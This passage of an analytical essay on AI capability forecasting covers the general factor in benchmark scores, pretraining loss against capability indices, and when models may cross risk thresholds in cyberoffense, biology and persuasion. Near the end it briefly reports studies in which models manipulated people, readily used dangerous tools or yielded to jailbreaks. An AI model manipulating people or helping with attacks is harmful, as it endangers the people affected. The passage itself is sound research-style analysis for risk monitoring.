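| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | – |

In Krakauer's interpretation, the general factor was strongest when all the leading companies were building larger models in much the same way, and it weakened as the companies began to specialise. It weakened further with *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. In the last period, a second component accounted for nearly all the remaining variation. It seemed to separate models good at hard mathematics and science from models good at recall.

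The last period includes only four models, too few to support much of this. For normally distributed scores, the correlation between two unrelated tests taken by four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. With four unrelated tests, the first component would explain around 60% of the variance on average, so the observed 64% is close to what noise alone would produce. Krakauer could not apply parallel analysis to this period and calls the two-factor pattern descriptive. The differences among the four models fit the explanation about reasoning, which makes it a reasonable hypothesis to test on more models, but they can't show whether the general factor has weakened since 2024.

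A fall in correlations could also simply reflect high scores. By late 2024 the best models scored around 90% on several of these benchmarks. When all the models are close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise, so correlations drop even if the underlying skills are as closely linked as before.

The earlier fall, from 92% to 77% on five benchmarks, has better support. In both periods the first component was clearly larger than chance would produce. Krakauer argues that the decline must be real because a six-month period is too short for much of a time trend. But the earlier period lasted a year and included GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. A wider range of ability would by itself raise the first component. With seven models in each group, one unusual model can also make a large difference. When Krakauer added models one at a time in order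 of release, the first component on the four benchmarks never fell below 90%.

Krakauer also found that, after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the residuals were negative, and reads this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the five benchmarks had almost equal weights. Each model's five residuals must therefore add up to roughly zero, so if one is high, others have to be low. Residuals with no other pattern would have an average correlation of about −0.25, and the actual average was −0.24.

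Among models of equal general capability, scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were scores on school arithmetic and short programming exercises (0.53). Programming and science had a correlation of −0.68, so models that were better at programming tended to be worse at science questions. Of Krakauer's five benchmarks, these two are the closest to coding and biology, although most questions in GPQA, the science benchmark, are about chemistry and physics. The general component was still much larger than this difference between programming and science.

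### Which correlation matters for crossing dates

In the invented example, the pooled correlation was 0.96 and the correlation within a quarter was 0.08. Either could arguably be used to think about risk thresholds.

The pooled figure is more relevant here because models cross thresholds in calendar time. Suppose the thresholds for coding and biology are both 60 points. Both trends reach 60 after three years, and 5 points of noise equals only three months of progress. The first models to cross the two thresholds would probably appear within a few months of each other, even though the skills share nothing except the trend. A government that saw only the 0.08 figure might wrongly expect a long gap between the two crossings.

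The correlation within a short period is better for interpreting surprising scores. In the invented example, a new model scoring 10 points above the trend in coding would be no reason to expect an unusual score in biology. But if distances from the trend have a correlation of 0.71, as they did on Krakauer's benchmarks, and the two skills vary equally around their trends, the best guess is that the model is also 7 points above the trend in biology. At 20 points a year, that is about four months of progress. An alarming coding result would then be a good reason to test biology immediately.

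The correlation between two skills within a period is a better guide than the pooled correlation to what would happen if developers changed their priorities, because the pooled correlation would be just as high if companies had simply worked on both skills. The correlation within a period is evidence of a real link between the skills, but not proof, since a company with more money or better staff may do better work on each skill separately.

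Neither correlation measures how fast the skills improve. If biology rose by 10 points a year instead of 20, with the same noise, the pooled correlation would still be about 0.90. But coding would reach 60 points after three years and biology after six.

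## Models with the same pretraining loss and different abilities

Test scores could rise together because a model's skills share a source, or because companies work on all of them at once. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham describes an extreme version of each. In the "deep" version, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only improve that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" version, a model has many separate abilities, and work on one doesn't improve the others. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve all of them.

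Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Some years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary web text beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

A company that never trains its models to persuade people may still end up with persuasive models, depending on which explanation is closer to the truth.

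### Three theories of human test scores

Psychologists have argued about the same question for more than a century. Spearman believed that a single cause, a kind of mental energy, produced all the correlations he found between tests. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that the mind has a great many small, independent components, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In his theory, two tests correlate because their samples overlap, so no single cause is needed.

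Suppose there are $N$ components that all vary equally, and that test A draws on a random fraction $p_A$ of them and test B on a fraction $p_B$. On average the tests share $N p_A p_B$ components, and the correlation between them is

$$r = \frac{N p_A p_B}{\sqrt{N p_A}\,\sqrt{N p_B}} = \sqrt{p_A}\,\sqrt{p_B}$$

If each test uses half of the components ($p = 0.5$), the correlation is 0.5. A correlation of 0.73, the median in Epoch's benchmark data, would require each benchmark to use about 73% of them. When a single factor causes all the scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Thomson's formula has the same form, with $\sqrt{p}$ as the loading. Factor analysis will therefore find one strong general factor even in data that contain no general cause, so finding one doesn't show that a general cause exists.

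In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a theory of mutual reinforcement, in which skills begin independent and help each other grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version with two skills, each skill's final level is its own starting value plus a fraction $m$ of the other skill's final level. If the starting values are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final levels is $2m/(1+m^2)$, which is 0.8 when $m = 0.5$.

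Krakauer points out that Thomson and van der Maas accept the general factor as a statistic but deny that it is a cause. Their theories differ from Spearman's, and from each other, on what happens when someone deliberately improves one skill. In Spearman's theory, Latin lessons that leave mental energy unchanged improve only Latin. In Thomson's, they also improve other skills, to the extent that those skills use the same components. In van der Maas's, they improve other skills because skills reinforce each other. In the two-skill example, adding 10 points to one starting value raises that skill by 13.3 points and the other by 6.7.

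All three explanations could be partly true of language models. Pretraining resembles Spearman's single cause, since one process affects every skill that appears in the text. Practice at fixing software may work more as Thomson described. It could strengthen habits such as checking intermediate results, which would help with a failed laboratory procedure but do little for writing a speech. Mutual reinforcement is also plausible, because a model that can program can write itself tools for mathematics and science.

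Under the contingent explanation, the common cause lies outside the model, in the developer's budget. The closest human parallel is a school that adds hours in every subject. Its pupils' marks would rise in all subjects together, but their French would stop improving if the school cancelled the extra French lessons.

Krakauer distinguishes mechanisms from statistics somewhat differently. A general factor would count as a mechanism if it came from the models' shared design or from the task of predicting text, but would be closer to a mere statistic if it came from shared training text. This distinction is hard to apply to pretraining, because predicting text produces skill only in what the text contains. For risk thresholds, shared training text is as real a cause of the factor as shared design.

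### What pretraining loss measures

Since correlations can't separate these explanations, it helps to find models that differ in one stage of training but not the other. Until late 2026 outsiders had little data for this, because AI companies rarely published their pretraining losses. Then OpenAI and Anthropic both published theirs within two weeks of each other.

To calculate the loss, one takes text that the model has not seen and looks up the probability it gave to each *token* (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. In the example that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses, the model sees "I really like" and the token to predict is "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

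$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

A token has a loss of 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 1.39 if the model gave it 25%. An average loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the correct token, and an average loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats this number as a measure of intelligence. A good predictor is also a good compressor, since likely tokens can have short codes, and Pachocki argues that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. This is close to the deep explanation. Predicting the next line of a chemistry paper takes some knowledge of chemistry, and predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, so a model that predicts everything better should be better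 at both.

The figures cover 13 OpenAI models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), quotes a comment by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. So even if lower loss did cause every skill to improve, the loss curve alone wouldn't show when any of them would cross a risk threshold.

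### Equal loss and unequal scores

Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how fast they advance. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect what the reinforcement learning stage adds. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the numbers, some of which are in the table.

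| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI models (OpenAI's loss scale)* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| *Anthropic models (Anthropic's loss scale)* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
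| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses aren't comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Comparisons within a company are more informative.

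GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Some of it also comes from o3 working through a problem at length before answering. Pretraining loss doesn't measure the effect of either. Scores also rose by 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models between June 2024 and February 2025, while the loss stayed constant.

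GPT-4.5 makes the comparison more useful because it was larger than GPT-4o but lacked o3's training in long reasoning. Better pretraining seems to have added about 10 points to OpenAI's models at that time, and later training about 22. A company that judged its models by loss alone would have thought GPT-4.5 more capable than o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower.

A bias in Anthropic's version of the index probably doesn't explain these gaps. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, close to Anthropic's figures. Epoch also found that the best score rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training, compared with 14 points a year among reasoning models.

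Loss is still a useful guide to capability. For the seven Anthropic models from June to November 2026 with published figures for both, the correlation between loss and index score is −0.95. Part of this comes from both numbers changing over time, the same shared-trend problem that affects benchmark correlations. Even in this group, the unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. Kaplan's summary, which Faisal quotes, is that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. A safety team therefore has reason to test a model with a low loss, and no reason to skip the tests because the loss hasn't changed.

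### Doubts about the loss figures

OpenAI measured its models' losses on text from its own codebase, and acknowledges that the sample was small. Two models with the same loss on code may have different losses on biology papers, so OpenAI's figures are direct evidence only about code. The companies could still be right that loss tracks general ability.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's account of the same analysis, so capability does not follow from loss by a fixed formula. One possible reason is a change in the training text. Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come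 from working out how much code to include, and a larger share of code would lower the loss on code without improving the model equally in every other subject.

Small differences in loss are also hard to interpret for technical reasons. OpenAI changed the way it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi is not sure that the published figures correct for this. A developer can also worsen a model's loss without harming its final performance, for instance by changing how training slows down towards the end. These problems matter much less for Kaplan's argument, because no one has suggested that an error in measuring loss could produce a 22-point difference in benchmark results.

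### How widely the gains from later training spread

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. thezvi concludes that the company's progress came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Benchmark scores in different subjects kept rising together over roughly the same period.

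This is a problem for the simplest version of the deep explanation, in which pretraining is the common cause and later training only brings out its effects. If only pretraining could improve many skills at once, a period of flat pretraining loss should have produced models with a few much-improved skills and many unchanged ones. Many skills improved instead, so later training must have raised them too. This could be because learning to reason about mathematics and code helps with other subjects, which would be a deep cause in a different stage of training. Or developers may have trained on so many kinds of task that few subjects were left out, as the contingent explanation predicts.

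An index score doesn't show whether a model improved across the board or only in some areas. A rise of 22 points might mean that o3 was 22 points better on every benchmark, or that it was roughly 44 points better on half of them, such as those in mathematics and software, and no better on the rest.

Epoch AI found that progress on three of its four measures of capability sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. But those measures lean towards programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

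The timing of the acceleration at individual companies suggests that training methods caused it. OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts begun in 2024. Its author suspects that each company's scores accelerated when it began large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning. If so, the same change in method accelerated a broad index by a similar amount at both companies. The data are sparse, though, and others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help its staff write code.

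Companies' spending on specialised training is evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises, according to 机器之心. If practice at one kind of work carried over fully to the others, companies would have little reason to pay for so many environments. Epoch AI's Burnham regards heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence than the "Claudiness" component. But the spending doesn't prove that gains fail to spread. A company might buy practice in accounting because general skill takes a model 80% of the way and customers want the rest.

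The unevenness of Claude models is also evidence of how much later training on one skill improves others. Years of work on software did not make them as strong in mathematics as in software, although the two subjects are about as similar as any pair of benchmark categories. This carry-over therefore seems to be incomplete even between closely related skills. But it can't be close to zero unless developers trained separately for nearly everything that the benchmarks test.

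A cleaner test would use several copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would train one copy only on mathematics, another only on code and a third on both, then test all of them on subjects absent from the training, such as diagnosing a failed experiment or changing a reader's mind. Dividing the gain on an untrained subject by the gain on the trained one would give a carry-over rate for that pair. Researchers can't calculate this rate from the published comparisons of loss, because the developers of o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet haven't disclosed the mixture of tasks used to train each model.

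### A skill that nobody trains for

The deep explanation predicts that a skill no developer works on will improve steadily, in proportion to its loading on the general factor. If the loading is 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average in general capability should be 0.8 standard deviations above average in that skill. The strict contingent explanation predicts no improvement. The most likely result is somewhere in between, because pretraining text covers almost every subject people write about and later training seems to carry over partly to other skills.

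GPT-4.5 and o3 offer a way to make this prediction more precise. Suppose that the 10 points GPT-4.5 gained over GPT-4o, mostly from pretraining, apply in full to a skill that OpenAI never trained for. Suppose also that a share $s$ of o3's 22-point gain carries over to it. Then o3 should be the better of the two at that skill only if

$$22s > 10, \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.45$$

If the deep explanation also holds for later training, o3 should lead by about 12 points on every skill, including obscure ones. If later training mostly improves the skills it targets, GPT-4.5 should score higher on the skills OpenAI didn't target. A close result wouldn't mean much because the numbers are rough, and outsiders would have to guess which skills OpenAI left out. But a consistent pattern across a dozen unusual tests would be hard to dismiss.

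The mixed explanation also implies that untrained skills have improved at an uneven rate. From 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat, they should have improved mainly where they overlapped with reasoning, mathematics and code. Loss has been falling quickly since early 2026, and skills that gained little from reinforcement learning may have started to catch up. If OpenAI's lower loss on code reflects better prediction in general, past progress in a neglected domain would be a poor guide to how soon models will reach that domain's risk threshold.

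## How a shared factor translates into crossing dates

Even if one general capability factor drove every dangerous skill, models could reach the risk thresholds years apart. The gaps depend on how much general capability each threshold requires and how quickly the best models are improving.

### From a threshold to a date

Suppose that a model's skill in domain $i$ is

$$S_i = a_i + b_i\,g + e_i$$

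where $g$ is the general factor and $e_i$ is the residual. The constant $a_i$ sets the baseline, and the slope $b_i$ is the number of points the skill gains when $g$ rises by one point. The slope is separate from the loading, so a skill can follow the general factor perfectly and still improve slowly.

If the threshold is $T_i$, a model with no residual reaches it when its general capability is

$$g_i^* = \frac{T_i - a_i}{b_i}$$

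If the best models' general capability rises by $v$ points a year, the gap between the crossing dates in domains $i$ and $j$ is

$$t_j - t_i = \frac{g_j^* - g_i^*}{v}$$

The predicted gap depends only on the two levels of $g$ and the speed, not on the correlation between the two skills. A weak correlation makes the real dates differ more from the predicted ones.

In the invented example below, each threshold is a score of 60 on a test of that skill. There are no residuals, so the skills are perfectly correlated.

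| Domain | Skill | Level of $g$ needed | Gap after previous crossing, at 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberoffense | $-240 + 2g$ | 150 | – | – |
| Biology | $-96 + g$ | 156 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months |
| Persuasion | $-22.5 + 0.5g$ | 165 | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |

At 15 points a year, models cross the first and last thresholds a year apart. Doubling the speed halves both gaps.

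A rise of 15 points a year is realistic for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In an analysis of models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 15.5 points a year since April 2024, with a 90% range of 13 to 18. Before that, it had risen by 8.3 points a year. At that earlier rate, the gaps in the example would be almost nine months and 13 months. If AI systems speed up AI research, the remaining gaps will shrink again.

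A strong general factor also makes crossing one threshold a more informative warning about the others. If a government knew the levels in the table, it could predict from a crossing in cyberoffense that biology was about five months away. If the skills were unrelated, biology might be a month or a decade away, and the cyberoffense crossing wouldn't help the government estimate which. Nobody knows the actual levels, because companies haven't worked out how much general capability each threshold requires.

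### Residuals and releases

A model with a biology residual of +5 reaches the biology threshold when its general capability is 151 instead of 156. At 15 points a year, this brings the biology crossing forward by four months, to less than a month after the cyberoffense crossing. In general, a residual of $e_i$ shifts the date by $e_i/(b_i v)$ years. The same 5 points would shift the cyberoffense date by only two months and the persuasion date by eight. Dates are therefore hardest to predict for skills that improve slowly as general capability rises.

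Residuals can also change the order of the crossings. Suppose one developer is ahead in every domain, and its residuals in cyberoffense and biology are independent, each with a standard deviation equivalent to 5 points of general capability. The expected gap between the two crossings is still 4.8 months, but its standard deviation is 5.7 months, so the developer would cross the biology threshold first about one time in five.

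When there are several developers, the first to cross a threshold sets the crossing date, and it may not have the best general model. Suppose five developers have equally capable general models, with independent residuals that have the same spread. The largest of the five biology residuals will be about 5.8 points on average, which brings the first crossing forward by almost five months. A government that watched only general scores would tend to expect crossings too late in the domains where residuals are largest.

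The example so far treats progress as continuous, but models arrive in separate releases. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record of 136.6 on the ECI in September 2024, and the next record was o1's 142.7 on 17 December. o1 would have crossed thresholds at 137, 140 and 142 on the same day. With steady progress at the average pace since then, the first and last crossings would have been about four months apart.

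Jumps of that size are rare in the public record. The next eleven record-setting models, up to June 2026, improved on the previous best by an average of 1.8 points, and never by more than 3.2. If every record raises the best score by $J$ points, and the thresholds fall at random places between releases, the chance that one release crosses two thresholds $d$ points apart is

$$P = 1 - \frac{d}{J} \quad \text{if } d < J$$

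and zero otherwise. For thresholds 3 points apart, the chance is one in two with jumps of 6 points and zero with jumps of 1.8. Frequent small releases therefore preserve more of the warning time than rare large ones.

The timing of model releases can also widen the gap between crossing dates. Epoch's trend line passes 150 and 156 about five months apart, but the first models to reach those scores, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out six months apart.

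Some releases improve many skills at once. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced state-of-the-art results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science for a single model. OpenAI also judged that the model had met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model may have acquired these skills weeks or months apart during training, but the public saw only the release date, so the crossings may look closer together than they were.

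Imprecise scores make small gaps hard to detect. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, one of the best models of early 2026, runs from 159 to 165, which is as wide as the gap between the first two thresholds in the example. Scores also change when Epoch adds data and refits the index. Its September 2026 table put Claude Opus 4.5 at 150, but Epoch AI's more recent *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists it at 152. That 2-point difference equals almost two months of progress.

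### Lags between time horizons

Time horizons allow a similar calculation. If the horizon in one domain is $k$ times shorter than in another, and both double every $d$ months, the weaker domain will reach any given horizon later by

$$\text{lag} = d \log_2 k$$

For example, if the horizon in one domain is one-eighth as long as in another, it has to double three times to reach the other's current length. With a doubling time of four months, that takes a year.

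The doubling time matters as much as the gap. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days, or 6.4 months, for 2019 to 2025. Recent progress has been faster. A lead researcher at METR wrote in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

| How many times shorter the horizon is | Doublings behind | Lag with 3.5-month doubling | Lag with 4-month doubling | Lag with 6.4-month doubling |
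|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3.5 months | 4 months | 6.4 months |
| 40 | 5.3 | 19 months | 21 months | 34 months |
| 100 | 6.6 | 23 months | 27 months | 43 months |

The ratios of 40 and 100 come from a comparison of nine benchmarks, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR didn't run new experiments. It chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long each task takes a person and find public scores for leading models. It then fitted the curve

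$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

where $h$ is the model's horizon and $t$ is the length of the task, with a correction for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, a model succeeds on 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 35% of tasks twice as long and 23% of tasks four times as long.

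The best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and several kinds of programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer or a website were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR estimated that computer use lagged these other areas by about two years, which matches the four-month column of the table.

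METR calls the estimate for OSWorld, the main desktop benchmark, highly uncertain. METR had only overall scores for that benchmark, so it had to assume the slope of 0.6. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of ten-minute tasks. Its horizon is 47 seconds with a slope of 0.6, but 2.8 minutes with a slope of 1.2. At a four-month doubling time, this difference equals about seven months of progress.

Computer use also may not keep improving at the same rate as other capabilities. The OSWorld paper found that more than 75% of the failures it sampled involved inaccurate mouse clicks. If one weak skill, such as clicking accurately, causes most failures, fixing it could quickly eliminate the lag. But models also did badly on WebArena, where they can read the page as text, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

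Self-driving was improving much more slowly. The horizon of Tesla's system, measured by how long it drove before a person took over, doubled about every 20 months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time. When doubling times differ this much, the slower domain's lag keeps growing. However, Tesla's system is a separate product from the language models, and METR thinks Waymo, a rival, was probably far ahead of it. Tesla's doubling time shows that AI fields can progress at very different rates, but it is weak evidence about skills within a single language model.

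More recent figures also point to large differences. In January 2026, METR's researcher repeated the 40-to-100-fold range for computer use, citing the same 2025 analysis. He or she also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Epoch AI put the model's horizon on METR's software tasks at about two hours, which is 60 times as long, or about six doublings. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will span several orders of magnitude.

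Risk thresholds may also require different horizons. Suppose cyberoffense becomes dangerous at a horizon of eight hours, and autonomous research at 40 hours, a working week. Even if models always had equal horizons in both, they would cross the second threshold 2.3 doublings, or about nine months, after the first. Models could also cross a threshold first in a domain where their horizon is shorter, if that threshold is low enough. If their horizon for laboratory advice were four times shorter than for cyberoffense, but an hour of reliable advice were enough to cause concern, they would cross the biology threshold when their cyberoffense horizon was only four hours. They would reach the eight-hour cyberoffense threshold one doubling, or about four months, later.

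Differences in required reliability can separate crossing dates just as much. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.6, the horizon at 80% success is one-fifth as long as the horizon at 50%, so models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about nine months after they reach 50%. At 98% success the lag would be about 26 months, although METR warns that existing benchmarks are too small and noisy to measure horizons at such high reliability. An attacker who can try again may be dangerous with a model that succeeds half the time, but a company might need higher reliability before leaving a research project to a model.

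### How closely tests of dangerous skills follow the general factor

These calculations apply to risk domains only if dangerous skills depend on general capability. The evidence that they do is strong for hazardous knowledge. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a general capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks. That component captured 70.8% of the variance. The researchers compared these capability scores with the models' scores on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers.

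The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. The paper reports them as negative because it treats wrong answers as safer. The ordinary benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Hazardous knowledge therefore seems to follow the general factor about as closely as ordinary academic knowledge does.

The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger, and this wide range raises the correlations. Training compute alone had a correlation of 0.911 with biology knowledge. This supports the idea that pretraining larger models on more text teaches them more about everything, including dangerous subjects. But someone who can answer questions about computer security may not be able to break into a computer.

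For *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested the practical hacking skills of 18 models on the 40 security-competition problems in Cybench, running three of the models both with and without extended reasoning. Models with higher scores on the lab's capability measure solved more problems, but that measure is partly made up of security quizzes, so a test from another field is a better check. The lab's published results imply a correlation of about 0.85 between scores on Cybench and GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test.

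Some residuals were still large. GPT-4o scored 50% on GPQA Diamond and the largest Llama 3.1 model scored 54%, but GPT-4o solved seven of the Cybench problems and the Llama model solved one. Each model had only one run per problem, so part of the difference may be luck.

Knowledge and practical skill also improved at different points on the scale. The smallest Llama model answered 83% of the questions correctly on CyberMetric, a security quiz, but solved none of the hacking problems in Cybench. DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% on the quiz and solved ten problems. Turning on extended reasoning in the small model Qwen-3-8B lowered its quiz score from 87% to 86% but raised the number of Cybench problems it solved from zero to two. A company that set its threshold by quiz score would record a crossing much earlier than one that used hacking problems, even though scores on both tests rise with general capability.

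Shanghai AI Lab concludes that models become a hacking risk only above a critical level of capability. The scores fit that conclusion, but a test with no easy problems would produce the same pattern even if skill rose smoothly, because all weak models would score zero. Either way, the straight line in the crossing-date model fits hacking scores near zero poorly, so a forecast based on the weakest models would put the crossing much too late.

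For persuasion, the linear relationship with general capability may break down at the high end. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study of people in which bigger models' advantage in persuasion mostly disappeared after accounting for basic task completion, such as staying on topic. If that holds generally, persuasion rises with general capability until models can do the task competently, then levels off. Models might cross a threshold below that plateau early, but general improvement alone might never get them past a higher one.

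The lab's early-warning lines show that thresholds can be far apart even when skills are correlated. By July 2025, most of the 18 models had crossed the line for persuasion, but none had crossed the line for cyberoffense. The lab couldn't rule out that most had also crossed the lines for biology and chemistry. These lines reflect the lab's judgement about what is dangerous, and a different judgement would change the order. The next edition, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), also tests how well models persuade other models, and those results may not carry over to people.

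A model's willingness to do harm follows the general factor much less closely than its knowledge does. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safe behaviour and general quality as rated by users. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Willingness may not even be a stable trait. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* describes a separate study of six models in six settings, in which the models that manipulated most in one setting were often not those that did so in another (average rank correlation 0.055).

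A model can become capable of helping with an attack before it will readily do so. Most thresholds concern capability, and companies use safeguards to delay the date on which a model will readily help.

Many of these correlations come from small samples. *FUSE* (2026) compared hazardous knowledge with defences against harmful requests in 12 models and found a correlation of 0.56, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.88. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) tested whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour by AI agents. The correlation between general knowledge and correctly identifying safe behaviour was 0.85 among the first nine models, but fell to 0.16 with 20 models. The choice of metric also mattered, since general knowledge had a correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe cases. The results for hazardous knowledge are more reliable because they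 come from 26 models and are similar in three subjects.

### Do capability scales have equal units?

Converting points into months assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which is doubtful. Benchmark scores, like finishing positions in a race, show which model is ahead but not reliably by how much.

The ECI gets its units from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that differs only in position and steepness. On any one benchmark, this makes a rise from 20% to 50% equal to a rise from 50% to 80%. If the curves could also differ in shape, one could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others without reordering the models, and still fit the scores about as well. The number of points between two models would change, with no obvious way to decide which version of the scale was right.

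The invented thresholds at 150, 156 and 165 show what this would affect. Suppose someone replaces $g$ with a new scale,

$$h = 2^{(g-150)/10}$$

On this scale the thresholds are at 1, 1.52 and 2.83. A model scores above 1.52 on the new scale exactly when it scores above 156 on the old one, so the crossing dates are the same and the gaps are still 4.8 and 7.2 months. Any rescaling that keeps the models in order leaves the dates unchanged.

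Forecasts do change with the scale. A forecaster who has seen the first two crossings might predict the third by drawing a straight line through them. This would put the third crossing 7.2 months away on the original scale and 12.2 months away on the new one. The forecaster can't tell from the data which prediction is better without a reason to expect steady progress on one scale in particular.

The main conclusions about past crossings, that perfectly correlated skills can reach their thresholds at different times and that one large release can cross several thresholds at once, don't need equal units. Ren and colleagues' correlations don't need them either, because they use only the order of the models. A residual is safe to use if it is expressed in time, for example by saying that a model is as good at biology as the typical leading model four months later.

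The apparent doubling of speed in 2024 is less certain. Benchmark developers design tests to distinguish between the models of their time. If newer benchmarks separate reasoning models more finely than older ones separated older models, the same amount of progress could produce more ECI points. Faster progress through the same levels would still shorten the gaps between crossing dates, but we can't tell from the ECI alone how much shorter they have become.

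Time horizons have a natural unit, but the same problem arises when they are used to measure capability. In Epoch AI's copy of METR's data, GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released three and a half months later, has one of 289 minutes. This gain is larger in minutes than all the progress up to GPT-5, but it is just over one doubling, compared with 4.7 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Neither unit is clearly the right one for measuring how much capability increased.

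METR's two-year lag for computer use can be checked without choosing a unit. In March 2025, the best models had horizons of about 100 minutes for software and 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes, for computer use. In the same data, the software horizon was 0.6 minutes for GPT-3.5 and 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, which was released in March 2023. The software horizon had therefore passed the March 2025 computer-use level about two years earlier. The forecast that computer use would take another two years to reach 100 minutes assumes that its horizon keeps doubling at the same rate.

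## Coding and cyberoffense

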